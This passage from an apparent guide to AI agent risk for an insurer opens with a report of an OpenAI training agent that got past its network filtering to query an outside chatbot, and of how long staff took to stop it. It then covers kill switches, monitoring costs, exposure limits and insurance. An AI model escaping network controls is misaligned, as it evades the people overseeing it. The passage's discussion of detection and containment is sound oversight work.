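On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in its network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first query got through. Someone on the staff acknowledged the alert within another three minutes. An automatic stop should have ended the training but didn't, so staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

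In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now contains and monitors its models. The measures include a central stop for research jobs, which halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the stop acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay occurs because stored copies of the permission to run take time to expire. If the control system fails, model output also stops.

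The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the job, whereas the two and a half hours in September included finding out what was wrong. The insurer could build a stop into its gateway that refuses all requests to Model A, along with a way to cancel transfers already waiting at the bank, but it would also have to detect the problem first. In the stress test, the teams did not suspect the model until 13:00, when the loss had reached $2.4 million. An immediate stop at that point would have saved only the last $1.0 million of the $3.4 million total.

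To save more, someone has to be willing to press the button early. If stopping needlessly for an hour costs $20,000 in overtime and a real fault costs $600,000 an hour, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above about 3%. The supervisor who saw the strange refunds at 11:00 could probably have justified stopping then.

Faster detection adds a running cost. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the insurer spends $50,000 a month on its models, a similar system would cost $10,000 a month. Noticing a strong fault an hour and a half sooner saves $900,000. If such faults occur at a rate of 1% a month, the average saving is $9,000 a month. That is slightly less than the monitoring costs, so the stronger reason to monitor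 is to catch weak faults that would otherwise run for weeks.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Expected shortfall at 99% for the 30 agents | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8 million | None | Everything |
| Lower payment limits | $2.4 million | Five hours of staff time a day | Losses from coding and customer service |
| Rule on payment accounts | $2.4 million | Building it, and handling changed accounts | False claims paid to the right account |
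| Fixed versions and staged rollout | $3.2 million | Testing, and longer on old versions | Serving errors, attacks, dispositions |
| Separate groups | $4.8 million | Less shared code | Common faults |
| Payment agents on Model B | $3.0 million to $4.8 million | Testing and skills for two models | Shared faults, and the shared cloud region |
| Central stop | $2.4 million if staff notice within four hours | Drills and false alarms | Faults that nobody notices |
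| No irreversible actions | Little change | Slower payments to new accounts | Losses that staff can recover |

The savings can't simply be added together, because several measures reduce the same $3.0 million. The account rule would save $2.4 million on its own, but only another $0.5 million once the lower limits are in place.

The limits also change the choice of agents to move. With the limits in place, moving the payment agents to Model B leaves $1.8 million on Model A. Moving the coding agents instead leaves $1.2 million on Model A and brings the total on Model B, including document review, to $1.5 million.

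### A limit for each dependency

A limit on each dependency keeps the exposure from creeping back as teams add agents. The insurer can lose $10 million in one event before it needs new capital. Suppose the board allows half of that for a fault in AI agents, because something else could go wrong in the same month, and takes two working days as the longest that a strong fault would run. Then

limit = acceptable loss ÷ days until the fault stops = $5 million ÷ 2 = $2.5 million

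of daily exposure on any one dependency. With the lower payment limits, Model A is at $2.4 million, which leaves room for one more coding agent. The insurer should also test the limit against a weak fault. One that is a tenth as strong and runs for 20 days would cost $4.8 million, still within the $5 million.

The limit for the cloud region is five working days of disrupted claims, which is as much as customers would tolerate. It is in days rather than dollars because an outage mostly causes delay. The outage in the stress test disrupted claims for eight working days, so the region is over its limit, and lowering payment permissions would not shorten the disruption.

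Nagaraj and Lee suggest that finance own the limit on financial losses, the security or privacy office the limit on data leaks, and compliance the limit on broken rules. None of them can accept more of one harm in return for less of another, such as more leaked records for lower losses. Only a risk committee or the board can make that choice. Some limits are absolute, such as a ban on agents sending medical files outside the firm. The board, the lawyers or a regulator sets these, and no manager should be able to approve an exception, even if the benefit seems to justify it.

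For ordinary limits, the insurer needs to decide in advance who can approve a breach. It shouldn't be the head of claims payments, who benefits from higher limits. The chief risk officer might approve a breach of up to 10% for up to 30 days, and the risk committee anything larger or longer. Each approval should have an end date and name the person who will bring the exposure back down.

### When to calculate again

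The insurer should recalculate total risk when the model version changes or when a shared template or tool changes. Nagaraj and Lee add that it should do so when a new kind of attack appears, since the old figures covered only known attacks. The insurer should also recalculate when it adds an agent, raises a payment limit, or learns that a vendor has changed the model inside its product.

It is easy to forget that staffing changes can raise exposure even when the agents stay the same. The insurer's staff recover half of the misdirected money because they notice two thirds of it in time and get back three quarters of what they notice. If the insurer moves some staff off payment checks and those who remain notice only a third of the money in time, they recover a quarter of it. Each payment agent's exposure then rises from $100,000 to $150,000, and Model A's exposure rises to $2.7 million, which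 is over its limit.

### One page for the board

| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Loss from one faulty day across all 40 agents | $2.8 million |
| Largest dependency | Model A, $2.4 million against a limit of $2.5 million |
| Expected shortfall at 99% for Model A's agents | $1.1 million if a common fault occurs in 0.4% of months, $2.4 million if in 1% |
| Longest disruption to claims | Eight working days against a limit of five |
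| Critical processes without a tested fallback | 3 of 5 |
| Time to notice and to stop | Latest drill results, with dates |
| Breaches and exceptions | Cloud region over its limit, with an owner and an end date |
| Harm that nobody can undo | Which agents can still cause it |
| Decision needed | Whether to keep using the handwriting tool |

The last entry follows from a gap in the dependency map. The vendor won't name the model behind the tool, and if it is Model A, the exposure is $2.7 million instead of $2.4 million. Showing both figures in the report lets the board choose whether to press the vendor, replace the tool or accept a possible breach.

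### What insurance pays for

The insurer can buy cover for its own losses, but its policies are least likely to pay for those caused by a fault in a shared model. Insurers already exclude some accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues, who include staff from QBE, Generali and the broker Aon, advise them to exclude whatever they can't currently insure, such as losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. The insurer might therefore receive no payment after a bad update to Model A.

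Much of today's insurance cover is *silent*, meaning that a cyber or liability policy doesn't mention AI agents and may or may not pay. More insurers will probably add exclusions at the next renewal, because they may have underestimated the risk. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

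Where a policy does cover losses, the payment depends a lot on how it groups them. Suppose the firm bears the first $1 million of each event. If the policy treats a faulty day on Model A as one event, the insurer pays $3.8 million of a $4.8 million loss. If it treats each agent's loss as a separate event, the insurer pays nothing, because no agent loses more than $500,000. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider stating in the contract what makes several losses count as one event.

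They also think that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry works together, though several of them work for companies that would sell it. For now, the insurer should leave insurance out of its Model A figure. It can ask its broker for a written answer on each of its four stress scenarios, including how many events the scenario would count as.
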